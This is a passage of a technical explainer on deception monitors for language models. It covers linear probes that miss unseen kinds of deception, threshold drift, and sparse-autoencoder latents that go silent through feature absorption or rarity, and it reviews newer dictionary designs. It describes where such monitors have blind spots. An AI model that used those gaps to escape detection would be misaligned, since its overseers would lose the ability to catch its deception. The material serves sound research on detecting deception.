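| 5 | 64% | 20% | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 52% | 26% | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| No limit | 37% | 37% | 0.92 | 0.92 |

### More kinds, or a stronger shared direction

Training on more subcases helps the probe detect new ones because it reduces the weight on each direction that doesn't transfer. Between K = 2 and K = 10, the contribution of a trained subcase's own direction to its average score falls from 2 to 0.4, while the shared direction g still contributes 1. The weight vector also gets shorter, which reduces the noise in the score. But recall on a new subcase can't exceed 37%, however many subcases are in the training set, because even a probe pointing exactly along g has a d of only γ/τ = 2.

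Strengthening the shared direction raises recall much more. With γ = 1.8 and only two trained subcases, recall on a new subcase is 69%. With γ = 0, a new subcase scores exactly like harmless text, so recall is 1% and the AUROC is 0.5 whatever K is. A probe trained on two subcases would still have an AUROC of 0.98 on them, so good results on trained subcases don't show that a shared direction exists. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports something close to the γ = 0 case for truth probes.

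A developer can't set γ directly, but it may depend on where in the network the probe reads. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) prove in *How are linear representations learned?* that, in networks simpler than a language model, a concept's directions in different contexts line up less well after a nonlinear step than just before it. Removing nonlinearities in Google's Gemma 4 made these directions line up better and linear probes transfer better.

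There is also some evidence that varied training data helps probes generalise. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell factually correct answers from incorrect ones on up to 14 types of task, and tested them on three other types. Accuracy on the unseen types generally rose with the number of training tasks, whereas ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. However, their tasks are formats such as summarisation and short-answer questions, and a new format may differ from the old ones less than concealment differs from lying.

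### What one direction has to trade away

In the model, no linear probe that treats the two trained subcases equally catches more of them than the difference-of-means probe, which catches 87% of examples from the trained subcases but only 12% from new ones. A probe along g alone would catch 37% of examples from any subcase, trained or new. A developer who chooses between these two probes by their scores on known subcases will therefore pick the one that is worse on new subcases. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves a related result: a classifier that also uses environment-specific features can have a lower error rate on the known environments than the best classifier that uses only shared features.

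Liu and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they compared their two kinds of probe. Logistic regression had no advantage on unseen tasks, where it averaged 69.2% accuracy against 70.5% for difference of means. It adapted better when they added training data from the test datasets, rising to 79.1% while difference of means rose only to 71.6%.

### An AUROC of 0.79 and a recall of 12%

In this model, even an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of only 50% at a 1% false-positive rate. If trained and new subcases are mixed nine to one, like the lies and concealment in the earlier example, the overall AUROC is 0.97 and overall recall is about 80%, but the probe misses 88% of the examples from new subcases.

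All these figures also assume that the threshold stays correct. If the scores for all inputs, harmless or not, drift upwards by half a standard deviation, the AUROC doesn't change, but the false-positive rate goes from 1% to 3.4%. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found this kind of failure in probes that stayed fixed while the model under them changed. For one type of probe, AUROC moved by less than 0.01 in all nine settings, but in seven of them the false-positive rate was off its target by a factor of two or more. Resetting the threshold brought the rate to within a factor of two of the target in all nine.

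### Subcases that resemble each other

Even without their common direction, real subcases such as lying and fraud are unlikely to be orthogonal. If every pair of subcase directions has a cosine of 0.2, the effect is the same as strengthening the shared direction. γ² rises from 1 to 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8, and σ² falls from 4 to 3.2. For a probe trained on two subcases, recall on a new one rises from 12% to 35%.

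Suppose the new subcase resembles only one of the two trained ones, so that its own direction has a cosine of 0.5 with that one and zero with the other. Its average score is then 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 instead of 1, and recall is 49%. Adding eight unrelated kinds to the training set lowers recall to 38%, because they dilute the one direction that was helping. The same eight kinds raise recall on an unrelated new subcase from 12% to 26%. Adding variety is therefore a better policy when a developer has no idea what the next kind of deception will look like than when they do.

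### Subcases that point the other way

A new subcase can also score lower than harmless text. Suppose the lies in a training set are longer and more detailed than the honest answers, while concealment makes answers shorter. The probe will give detailed answers higher scores, so concealment will score lower. If the new subcase's own direction has a cosine of −0.5 with each trained one in the model with K = 2, its average score is 1 − 2 = −1, and d changes from 1.155 to −1.155. The AUROC drops from 0.79 to 0.21, and recall at the 1% threshold is about 1 in 4,000.

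Yang and colleagues derive a formula for a similar case, in which a probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red shapes and then has to sort blue ones:

error ≈ Φ(−α‖u‖ / 2τ)

Here u is the vector from the average blue circle to the average blue square, τ is the noise in the blue scores, and α is the cosine between u and the corresponding vector for red shapes. The probe does better than guessing when α is positive, and worse when it is negative. The formula favours the probe by placing the threshold at the midpoint between the two blue groups, which a monitor's operator cannot do for a kind of deception nobody has labelled.

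True and false statements provide a real example. Marks and Tegmark found that in LLaMA-2-13B, the direction separating true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y", while in the 70B model both kinds separated along a common direction. They suggest that a probe can pick up a feature that correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in another. One candidate is how closely the things in a statement are associated. Paris and France are closely associated, but the statement that Paris is in France is true and the statement that it is not is false. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it was 0.85 for statements about which country a city is in and −0.63 for the negated versions.

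Opposites are easy to handle once they are in the training data. *Truth is Universal* describes one truth direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements and another that flips between them. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) separates the two by adding and subtracting. If the truth direction is γg + σs for affirmative statements and γg − σs for negated ones, the sum is a multiple of g and the difference is a multiple of s. With the numbers used above, a probe trained only on affirmative statements has an AUROC of 0.03 on negated ones. Training on both gives a probe exactly along g, whereas training on unrelated kinds of statement only gets closer to g as more kinds are added. This may be why Marks and Tegmark's probes generalised better after training on statements and their opposites, even to datasets with a very different structure.

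### Unequal noise

Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The inverse-covariance correction mentioned earlier, known as Fisher's discriminant, is the standard way to account for this. It gives less weight to noisy directions, which maximises d for the kinds in the training set but can raise or lower recall on a new kind.

If K = 2 again and the noise along the two trained subcases' own directions doubles from 0.5 to 1, the difference-of-means probe catches 37% of trained cases and 5% of new ones, while Fisher's discriminant catches 55% and 24%. If the noise doubles along the shared direction instead, difference of means catches 55% and 7%. Fisher's discriminant then raises recall to 75% on trained cases but cuts it to 2% on new ones, because it puts less weight on the shared direction, the only one that new cases have in common with the training set.

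Equal noise in thousands of dimensions would also make the averages hard to estimate. With 200 deceptive and 200 harmless examples in 4,096 dimensions, errors in the two averages would distort w enough to reduce recall on the trained subcases from 87% to about 25%. In 200 dimensions, recall would fall only to 81%. The second figure is probably more realistic, because Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found that variation in their truth data was concentrated in at most about 200 of 8,192 dimensions. This would also help explain why ten examples per dataset were enough for Liu and colleagues.

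The assumption that scores are normally distributed holds up fairly well. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, the AUROC formula closely matched results on 24 datasets without adjustment. Some score distributions had heavy tails, mostly on the sycophantic lying data. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate depends on the tail of the harmless scores, so the model's recall figures are more sensitive to this assumption than its AUROCs.

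### Non-linear probes

A non-linear probe can avoid much of the trade-off on known subcases. One simple design uses a separate linear detector for each trained subcase and raises an alarm if any of them fires. With ten subcases, each detector can use a tenth of the false-alarm budget, which puts its threshold at 3.09 standard deviations. Each catches at least 92% of its own subcase, compared with 52% for the single direction. On a new subcase, however, the ten detectors together catch at most 14%, compared with 26% for the single direction, because they are fitted more closely to the known subcases.

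In practice the two types of probe often perform about equally. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared a linear probe with a small neural network on 12 combinations of model and dataset, and their AUROCs never differed by more than 0.01. Both were close to perfect on one of the datasets, which left little room for improvement.

In a harder test, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (*Telling FIBS*, 2026) trained four types of probe on 28 families of falsehood, then used them to detect AI agents carrying out hidden side tasks. On most of the larger models, the four AUROCs were within 0.05 of each other. The exception was Kimi K3, where linear probes reached 0.89, small neural networks reading the same activations reached 0.94, and two designs that combine many layers and tokens reached 0.98, so part of the improvement seems to come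 from reading more activations. The side tasks were also less of a new subcase than they appear. The probes read the agent's activations after a follow-up question about its conduct and a scripted "yes" or "no", and false answers to follow-up questions make up much of the training data.

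## Why can a dictionary feature for a general concept go silent on some of its cases?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary without labels, so a developer doesn't have to list the kinds of deception in advance. If one of the dictionary's latents is active on deceptive text, the developer could use it as a monitor. But SAE training rewards using few latents at a time, and it can reduce the number by switching off the latent for a general concept whenever a latent for a subcase is active. The general latent then misses those subcases, and a developer who looks only at the texts on which it is active won't notice.

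### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two parts. The encoder computes a strength for each latent:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here x is the model's activation, eᵢ is the latent's encoder vector, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent therefore works like a small linear probe that outputs zero below its threshold. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the latents' decoder vectors, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant vector:

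x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

The encoder vector determines when a latent is active, and the decoder vector determines what the latent adds to the reconstructed activation. The two vectors can point in different directions.

Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many activations:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the strength of every active latent and is weighted by λ. Multiplying each latent's strength by the length of its decoder vector prevents the SAE from lowering the penalty by pairing tiny strengths with very long vectors. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this loss to train dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they accounted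 for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

Another common design, the TopK SAE, has no penalty term and keeps only the k latents with the highest scores on each token. In either design, L0 is the average number of active latents, and a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary.

Templeton and colleagues found latents related to lying, sycophancy, power-seeking and other safety topics. They warned against reading too much into this, because knowing about lies is different from telling them. To check their interpretations of several simpler latents, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 texts on which each latent was active. This measures precision, the share of those texts that involve the concept. They found it harder to measure recall, the share of texts about the concept that activate the latent, because that requires an unbiased sample of such texts. A monitor with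 high precision and low recall rarely raises false alarms but misses many cases.

### Splitting and absorption

In larger dictionaries, several narrower latents often replace a broad one, which researchers call feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a simpler case, in which one latent was active on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those starting with a capital "L". Developers can handle splitting in a monitor by finding all the narrower latents and flagging a text when any of them is active.

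Feature absorption is harder to notice than feature splitting because the broad latent survives and still seems to stand for the general concept, even though it doesn't activate on some of the cases. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) illustrates the difference with two examples. A punctuation latent may split into latents for commas, periods and question marks. With absorption, a latent for numbers may remain but stop responding to dates and percentages once those have their own latents. Finding a latent for commas will probably lead someone to look for one for periods, but someone who finds a latent for numbers has little reason to check whether it covers dates.

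### Why sparsity favours absorption

Let p be the direction for a parent concept and c the direction for whatever is specific to one of its child concepts, where p and c are orthogonal unit vectors. A text that contains the parent but not this child has activation p. A text that contains the child has activation p + c, because every case of the child is also a case of the parent.

A faithful dictionary has one latent for p and another for c. On the activation p + c, both are active with strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ. In an absorbed dictionary, the child's latent has the decoder vector (p + c)/√2, which also has length 1. With strength √2, it rebuilds p + c on its own, so the parent's latent can stay off.

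| Activation | Parent and child latents, faithful | Penalty | Parent and child latents, absorbed | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| p + c | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and √2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both activations perfectly, so the absorbed one has the lower loss for any positive λ. In the absorbed dictionary, the parent's latent has the encoder vector p − c, which turns it off for p + c. The dot product of this vector is 1 with p and 0 with p + c. The latent's decoder vector is still p, so anyone who inspects only the decoder will think the latent represents the parent perfectly.

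Chanin and colleagues prove that a dictionary can move gradually from the faithful code to the absorbed one. As a parameter δ goes from 0 to 1, the parent's encoder vector is p − δc and the child's decoder vector is c + δp. The reconstruction is perfect at every δ. In the loss above, the penalty on p + c is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. (Their proof does not weight the penalty by decoder length, so their penalty falls from 2 to 1.) Training by small improvements can therefore reach full absorption without the loss ever rising. The proof covers only this family of dictionaries and does not show that absorption has a lower loss than every alternative.

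Absorption changes only the dictionary. The language model's activation is still p + c, and its dot product with p is still 1, so a linear probe along p gives the child the same score as any other case of the parent. Absorption makes a monitor miss the child only if the monitor reads the parent's latent instead of the activation.

### The toy model

Chanin and colleagues tested this on artificial data with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, using an SAE with four latents. One feature was present in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean latent per feature. The team then made one of the rarer features (the child) occur only together with the common one (the parent), still in 5% of inputs. The parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the decoder vector of the child's latent became a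 mixture of both directions.

With full absorption, the parent's latent is active on 20% of inputs when it should be active on 25%. Its precision is still perfect, but its recall is 80% overall and zero on the child, which is a silent miss of the kind described earlier. As a monitor, it has an AUROC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, because inputs with the child score zero, the same as every input without the parent.

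The gap results from a small reduction in the average penalty, from 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 to about 0.27. If the parent had several children that together covered all its cases, and each had its own latent, full absorption would mean the parent's latent never activated, just as in a complete split. Absorption of only some cases is misleading because the parent's latent still activates on enough of the others to look right.

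In real models, concepts vary in strength, which can make absorption partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength, the parent's latent fired alongside the child, but only at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, compared with 1.00 for the parent alone. When the parent's strength fell to 0.75, its latent did not fire at all. A merged latent always adds the parent and child in the same proportion, so the parent's own latent adds a small correction when there is more of the parent than usual. A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to the parent's latent would still miss the child.

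The effect can also occur when the child sometimes appears without its parent. When this happened 5% of the time, the parent's latent fired at 0.67 on inputs containing both.

Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in an SAE with no penalty term, which kept an average of two latents per input. Of the twelve features in its inputs, ten occurred independently with probability 0.15 each, the parent with probability 0.4, and the child in 60% of the parent's cases. An average input therefore contained 1.5 + 0.4 + 0.24 = 2.14 features, slightly more than the two latents available. Absorbing the parent into the child's latent reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.9. In this design, training favors absorption because the SAE can use the freed latent to represent something else, which improves reconstruction.

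### The word "short" in Gemma 2 2B

To look for absorption in a real language model, Chanin and colleagues chose a general concept with indisputable labels, the first letter of a word. They studied Google's Gemma 2 2B, which can usually complete a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:" after a few examples. They used SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a large collection that Google DeepMind released for this model.

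For each letter, they trained a logistic regression probe on the activations and picked the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe's direction. They compared the latent with the probe using F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The latents' F1 scores varied widely across SAEs, but no SAE did as well as the probes. Latents in sparser dictionaries tended to have high precision and low recall, and those in denser dictionaries tended to have the reverse.

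Latent 6510 in layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81. It was active on most words starting with S but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants such as "short" and "SHORT", was active on that word instead.

The decoder vector of latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on the other S words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction.

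Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model uses this component. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Removing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. When they repeated the test after removing only the S direction from latent 1085's contribution, the large effect disappeared. Latent 1085 had therefore taken over supplying the information that "short" starts with S. This is strong evidence for one word, and it closely matches the toy model.

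### How common are the gaps?

To count such cases, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main latents for the letter, including any pieces of a split latent. They counted such a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect on the model's answer had a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeded the next largest by at least 1.0. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classified correctly.

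They found absorption by this measure in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained themselves on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries, but adjusting the size or sparsity did not eliminate it, so later researchers have tried redesigning the dictionary.

The measure probably underestimates absorption because it excludes cases where two latents absorb the direction together or where the main latent fires weakly, as in partial absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it writes its answer. The SAEBench benchmark uses a broader score. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the main latent covers seven of a concept's ten cases and other latents cover the remaining three, so absorption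 is 30%.

A latent can also miss cases for reasons other than absorption. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, repeated the first-letter experiment with 36 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. In wide, sparse TopK dictionaries, absorption explained 50% to 71% of the words that a letter's main latent missed, but across all the dictionaries it explained only 19%. Some dictionaries had no latent for the letter. In other cases, the model encoded the letter weakly. For example, the latent for "b" missed Indonesian verbs starting with "ber". The probe could classify 84 of the missed verbs, but only one of them was a case of absorption.

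### Does the absorbing latent have to be a subcase?

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also dispute that absorption involves a child and its parent. Of the 7,067 absorbing latents they found, none was active only where the parent's latent was active. This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a latent is classed as absorbing when it fires where the parent's latent is inactive. The toy model, a textbook case of absorption, would also fail this test, because its two latents are never active together.

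A second, more convincing finding is that about half of the tokens on which the absorbing latents fired did not start with the relevant letter. In one dictionary, the main latent for "s" missed 682 test tokens. Of these, 486 were absorbed, 306 of them by a single latent. That latent responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "stasis" but also "isStatic", and only 56% of its tokens start with "s". "Contains st" therefore overlaps with "starts with s" rather than being a special case of it, and where they overlap, the dictionary uses the more specific latent.

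*Broken Latents*, a follow-up to the original absorption experiments, shows how this can happen without any hierarchy. The team trained an SAE with eight latents on four features, each of which occurred independently in 20% of inputs. The SAE used one of its spare latents to represent two of the features together. When both were present, this combined latent fired and the latents for the individual features did not.

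A list of subcases may therefore not cover all of a monitor's gaps. A latent for deception could in principle fail to activate on misleading software reports because another latent represents software reports in general, including honest ones. A developer would miss this gap if they tested only recognised kinds of deception, using examples from everyday conversation.

### From spelling to deception

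Spelling is only a stand-in for safety concepts such as deception, which are much harder to label. Chanin and colleagues say that a latent that misses some cases would be a problem in applications involving deceptive behaviour or bias, but they did not measure absorption for either.

The argument from sparsity applies beyond spelling, wherever a dictionary has a latent for a subcase that nearly always comes with the general concept. It does not establish how large the gaps would be, and results for other concepts suggest that a latent is rarely silent on an entire subcase. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested 1,628 concepts, most of them letters, prefixes and other features of spelling, along with 16 word lists such as weekdays and months. They assigned each broad concept a latent that was active on at least 70% of its tokens, if there was one. That latent was also active on at least 70% of a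 narrower concept's tokens in 78% to 98% of cases. These percentages are somewhat too favorable to the dictionaries, because the method excludes broad concepts without such a latent and many of the chosen latents were much broader than the concept. For letters, the latent covered nearly the whole concept but was typically active on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter itself.

### Latents near the cut-off

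In a TopK dictionary, a latent is active only if its score is among the k highest, so it can also go silent when other latents' scores rise slightly, even if its own hardly changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* by paraphrasing texts and checking whether the latents active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. They trained SAEs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with k set to 32, 64 or 128.

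Latents active on at least half of the inputs nearly always survived. Those active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs survived 65% of the time at k = 32, 59% at k = 64 and 50% at k = 128. Dictionary size made little difference. In the setting with the most crowded cut-off, latents just above the cut-off dropped out of the top k 94% of the time, and those furthest above it less than 1% of the time.

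These dropouts differ from absorption because the subcase stays the same and only the wording changes. Some may be legitimate, if a latent stands for a particular phrase that the paraphrase removes. A higher k improved the reconstruction but made the rarer latents less reliable. A developer could choose a dictionary with a lower k to stabilise these latents, but that could also increase absorption, which Chanin and colleagues found more of in sparser dictionaries. The two teams studied different models, and neither measured both effects in the same dictionary.

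### When the subcases disappear instead

Some researchers use "absorption" to mean nearly the opposite. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies dictionaries in which specific concepts lose their own latents and collapse into a shared family direction, so that apple, banana and pear are all represented as fruit. A monitor for the general concept would still work in such a dictionary, but its operator could not tell which subcase had triggered it.

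Their model gives each child the vector v + αrᵢ, where v is the family direction, rᵢ is a direction specific to the child and α is the size of the specific part. Suppose that k children are present in the same activation, where k is now a number of concepts and not a TopK budget. Each active latent costs λ. Using a separate latent for every child costs λk and rebuilds the activation perfectly. A single family latent costs λ but loses the specific parts, which adds a reconstruction error of α²k. The family latent is cheaper when λ is above

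λc = α²k / (k − 1)

*HiPACE* calls this a phase boundary. With α = 0.5, it is 0.5 for two children and about 0.31 for five. The family latent therefore wins sooner when more children appear together and when they differ less. With only one child present, the denominator is zero and the family latent never wins. This applies to a report whose only kind of deception is concealment, so the formula does not predict that concealment would collapse into deception there.

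In simulations that compared the two costs directly, the boundary was within 15% of the prediction in all 30 settings, which mostly confirms the algebra. When the team trained real TopK SAEs on the artificial data, the change happened about where expected in 12 of 16 settings.

They tested public SAEs for Pythia-160m, a small research model, on families of nouns from WordNet. For each family, they measured how much better the dictionary's decoder vectors matched the family direction than the directions of individual children. This gap should be larger in families with a lower predicted boundary. After controlling for family size, the rank correlation was −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11. They then fixed the method and applied it to new families, where the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. None of 500 random regroupings of the children produced correlations as strong.

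The result on new families is reassuring because the team developed this measure only after their preregistered one failed. The original test used the latent that fired most strongly on each word and required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the correlation was +0.41. The public SAEs have no λ, so the correlations test the predicted order of the families but not where the boundary lies. In a further experiment, adding the family direction to the model's activations had exactly the same median effect on its predictions as adding a child's direction. The evidence for shared family structure in these dictionaries is therefore better than the evidence for the boundary. *HiPACE* also states that its theorem does not predict the gaps that Chanin and colleagues measured.

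### Concepts too rare for a latent

A subcase may also lack its own latent because it is rare. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, but their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the chance of finding a latent depended closely on how often the word appeared in text similar to the training data.

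The chance that a dictionary had a latent for a concept passed 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. The largest dictionary had 34 million latents, but only about 12 million were ever active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so a concept had to appear roughly once in every 12 million tokens for an even chance. An unusual form of fraud could easily appear only once in a billion tokens, and by the same rule a dictionary would need about a billion latents in use to have an even chance of including it.

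A reconstruction can still contain information about a concept that has no latent of its own, because other latents can represent it in combination. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, a dictionary could represent New York City by combining a latent for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York state. A monitor could combine latents in the same way, but its developer would have to know which ones to combine.

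Rarity can even protect a subcase from absorption. If a subcase is too rare to have its own latent, no specific latent can absorb the general direction, and the general latent may remain active on that subcase. A larger dictionary might add a latent for the subcase, and the general latent might then stop firing on it. This is one plausible reason why Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries. A developer who has checked a general latent against a list of subcases therefore has to repeat the check after switching to a larger dictionary.

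## Do newer dictionaries or single neurons remove these gaps?

Redesigned dictionaries have sharply reduced absorption on the standard test, which concerns the first letter of a word. But a developer can't tell from this test whether a latent for deception covers every kind of deception. Monitors built from latents have also usually done worse than linear probes. Monitoring single neurons requires neither a dictionary nor labels. It detects harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers.

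### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, forces the first latents in its dictionary to rebuild the activation without help from the rest. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several nested dictionaries at once and add up their errors:

loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

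Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest dictionary, x̂₂ the reconstruction from the next one, which contains the smallest, and so on. (A further term discourages latents that are never active.)

The earlier example, with a parent direction p and a child direction c, shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smaller of two dictionaries contains the parent's latent and only the larger one also contains the child's. On the activation p + c, if the code is faithful, the smaller dictionary rebuilds p and leaves an error of ‖c‖² = 1. If the child's latent absorbs p, the parent's latent is off, so the smaller dictionary rebuilds nothing and its error is ‖p + c‖² = 2. The larger dictionary makes no error in either case. With a sparsity penalty of λ, counted once, absorption still reduces the penalty by about 0.59λ, but it now adds 1 to the error. It therefore lowers the total loss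 only if λ is above about 1.7.

This protection fails if both latents are in the smallest dictionary, because every term of the loss then includes both, and training favors absorption as much as before. Choosing the dictionary sizes at random for each training batch would help, because a boundary could then fall between any two latents. Bussmann and colleagues tried this, but fixed sizes scored slightly better on a real language model.

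The first experiment used a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent was active on female names and on words such as "she" and "girl". In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, as well as a female-names latent active on both.

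The larger test used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested dictionaries, the smallest with 2,048. The next table compares the result with that of a BatchTopK SAE, a TopK variant that fixes only the average number of active latents per token. In both, the average was 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
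| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE's tenfold drop in absorption is well worth the loss of two percentage points in reconstruction, though training also took about 50% longer. As the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, this design improved or held steady on almost all measures, while others often got worse. Moving to a larger dictionary is therefore less risky with the Matryoshka SAE than with the others.

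On Gemma, however, Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption only for first letters. The rate of 0.05 is an average, which could hide a latent that never activates on one rare subcase. They also tested single latents as classifiers on 35 tasks involving topics such as professions, sentiment and news, and Matryoshka latents beat BatchTopK latents at every sparsity level. That test is closer to monitoring, but it only compares dictionaries with each other.

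Success on artificial data is weaker evidence. In Bussmann and colleagues' toy model, the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true features almost perfectly, but it had 20 latents for 20 features in 20 dimensions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) also built synthetic data with known features, but SAEs recovered only 9% of them. A dictionary without absorption is of little use to a monitor if it has no latent for the concept.

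### Latents that need a parent

Two other designs build the hierarchy into the dictionary itself, so that a specific latent can be active only when its parent is. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, based theirs on the geometry that Park and colleagues had proposed, in which the vector for corgi is the vector for dog plus a refinement. (Park himself is a co-author of both papers.) A top-level SAE contains the general latents, each with its own small sub-dictionary. The reconstruction is

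x̂ = Σⱼ (zⱼdⱼ + uⱼ)

The sum runs over the k active general latents. Each contributes its decoder vector dⱼ, scaled by zⱼ, plus a refinement uⱼ from its sub-dictionary. The sub-dictionary works in a low-dimensional space, runs only when its general latent is active, and uses just one sublatent at a time.

Muchane and colleagues trained the design on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles in several languages. One general latent responded to marriage, including the Hindi and Serbian words for it, and had sublatents for divorce and engagement. With 16 or 64 sublatents per general latent, the design rebuilt activations better than a TopK SAE. It needed little extra computation, because most sub-dictionaries are inactive on any given token.

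A sublatent for corgis cannot replace the dog latent, because it is off whenever the dog latent is off. But the top level could still contain a separate corgi latent that absorbs the dog direction in the usual way. Two terms in the loss discourage this. The first rewards the top level for reconstructing the activation by itself, as in a Matryoshka SAE, but it has only a tenth of the weight of the main error. The second penalizes overlap between top-level latents. Muchane and colleagues are unsure whether this penalty separates concepts, but it greatly reduced the number of latents that never fired.

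Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, arrange the latents in a tree with up to four levels and ask what makes one latent the parent of another. Earlier work looked mainly at coverage, the share of the child's activations on which the parent is also active. Cao and colleagues show that even full coverage is not enough. One latent with no recognisable meaning was active on 20% of tokens and fully covered many specific latents. Another responded mainly to expressions of time such as "today" and "morning", but fully covered a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was also weakly active on those words.

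Their second condition concerns the decoder vectors. They train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which the child's latent is active and treat its weights d* as the child's true direction. The score for a pair is

S = min(d*·d_child, d*·d_parent)

A high score requires both decoder vectors to point towards the child's concept. The time latent scored well with a latent for Monday and badly with the one for political parties. But alignment alone is not enough, since a latent for the number prefixes "Mon" and "Poly" was even better aligned with Monday than the time latent.

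Tree SAEs enforce coverage with a gate that sets the child's strength to zero whenever the parent is inactive. For the second condition, they use a Matryoshka-style loss that trains the first level to rebuild the activation alone, the first two levels to rebuild it together, and so on. During training, Cao and colleagues also move unused latents to parents whose activations the dictionary rebuilds poorly.

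Tree SAEs were compared with three other designs, mostly in dictionaries of about 24,000 latents for GPT-2 small, and the absorption test again used first letters. They had about as much absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and less than TopK SAEs, and they reconstructed activations better than either. Matching Pursuit SAEs were the best at reconstruction but had more absorption than even TopK SAEs, so accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that a dictionary has no gaps. Tree SAEs also had many unused latents, and some of the parent-child pairs in the tree still failed the alignment condition.

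The gate can make a monitor miss more cases. If the deception latent misses a misleading software report, the gate also switches off the concealment latent below it. In an ordinary dictionary, the concealment latent could still fire, so a developer who flagged text when either latent fired could catch the report. The result for the time latent also shows a problem with counting any activation above zero as coverage when testing for gaps. A deception latent that is barely active on concealment will pass that test but miss concealment at a realistic threshold.

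### Are latents better monitors than probes?

Even a perfect hierarchy of latents would have to compete with a linear probe, which absorption doesn't affect. Two studies from 2025 found that classifiers using only a few meaningful latents generalised worse than linear probes. Such classifiers had been expected to generalise better because they should be less likely to pick up accidental differences in their training data.

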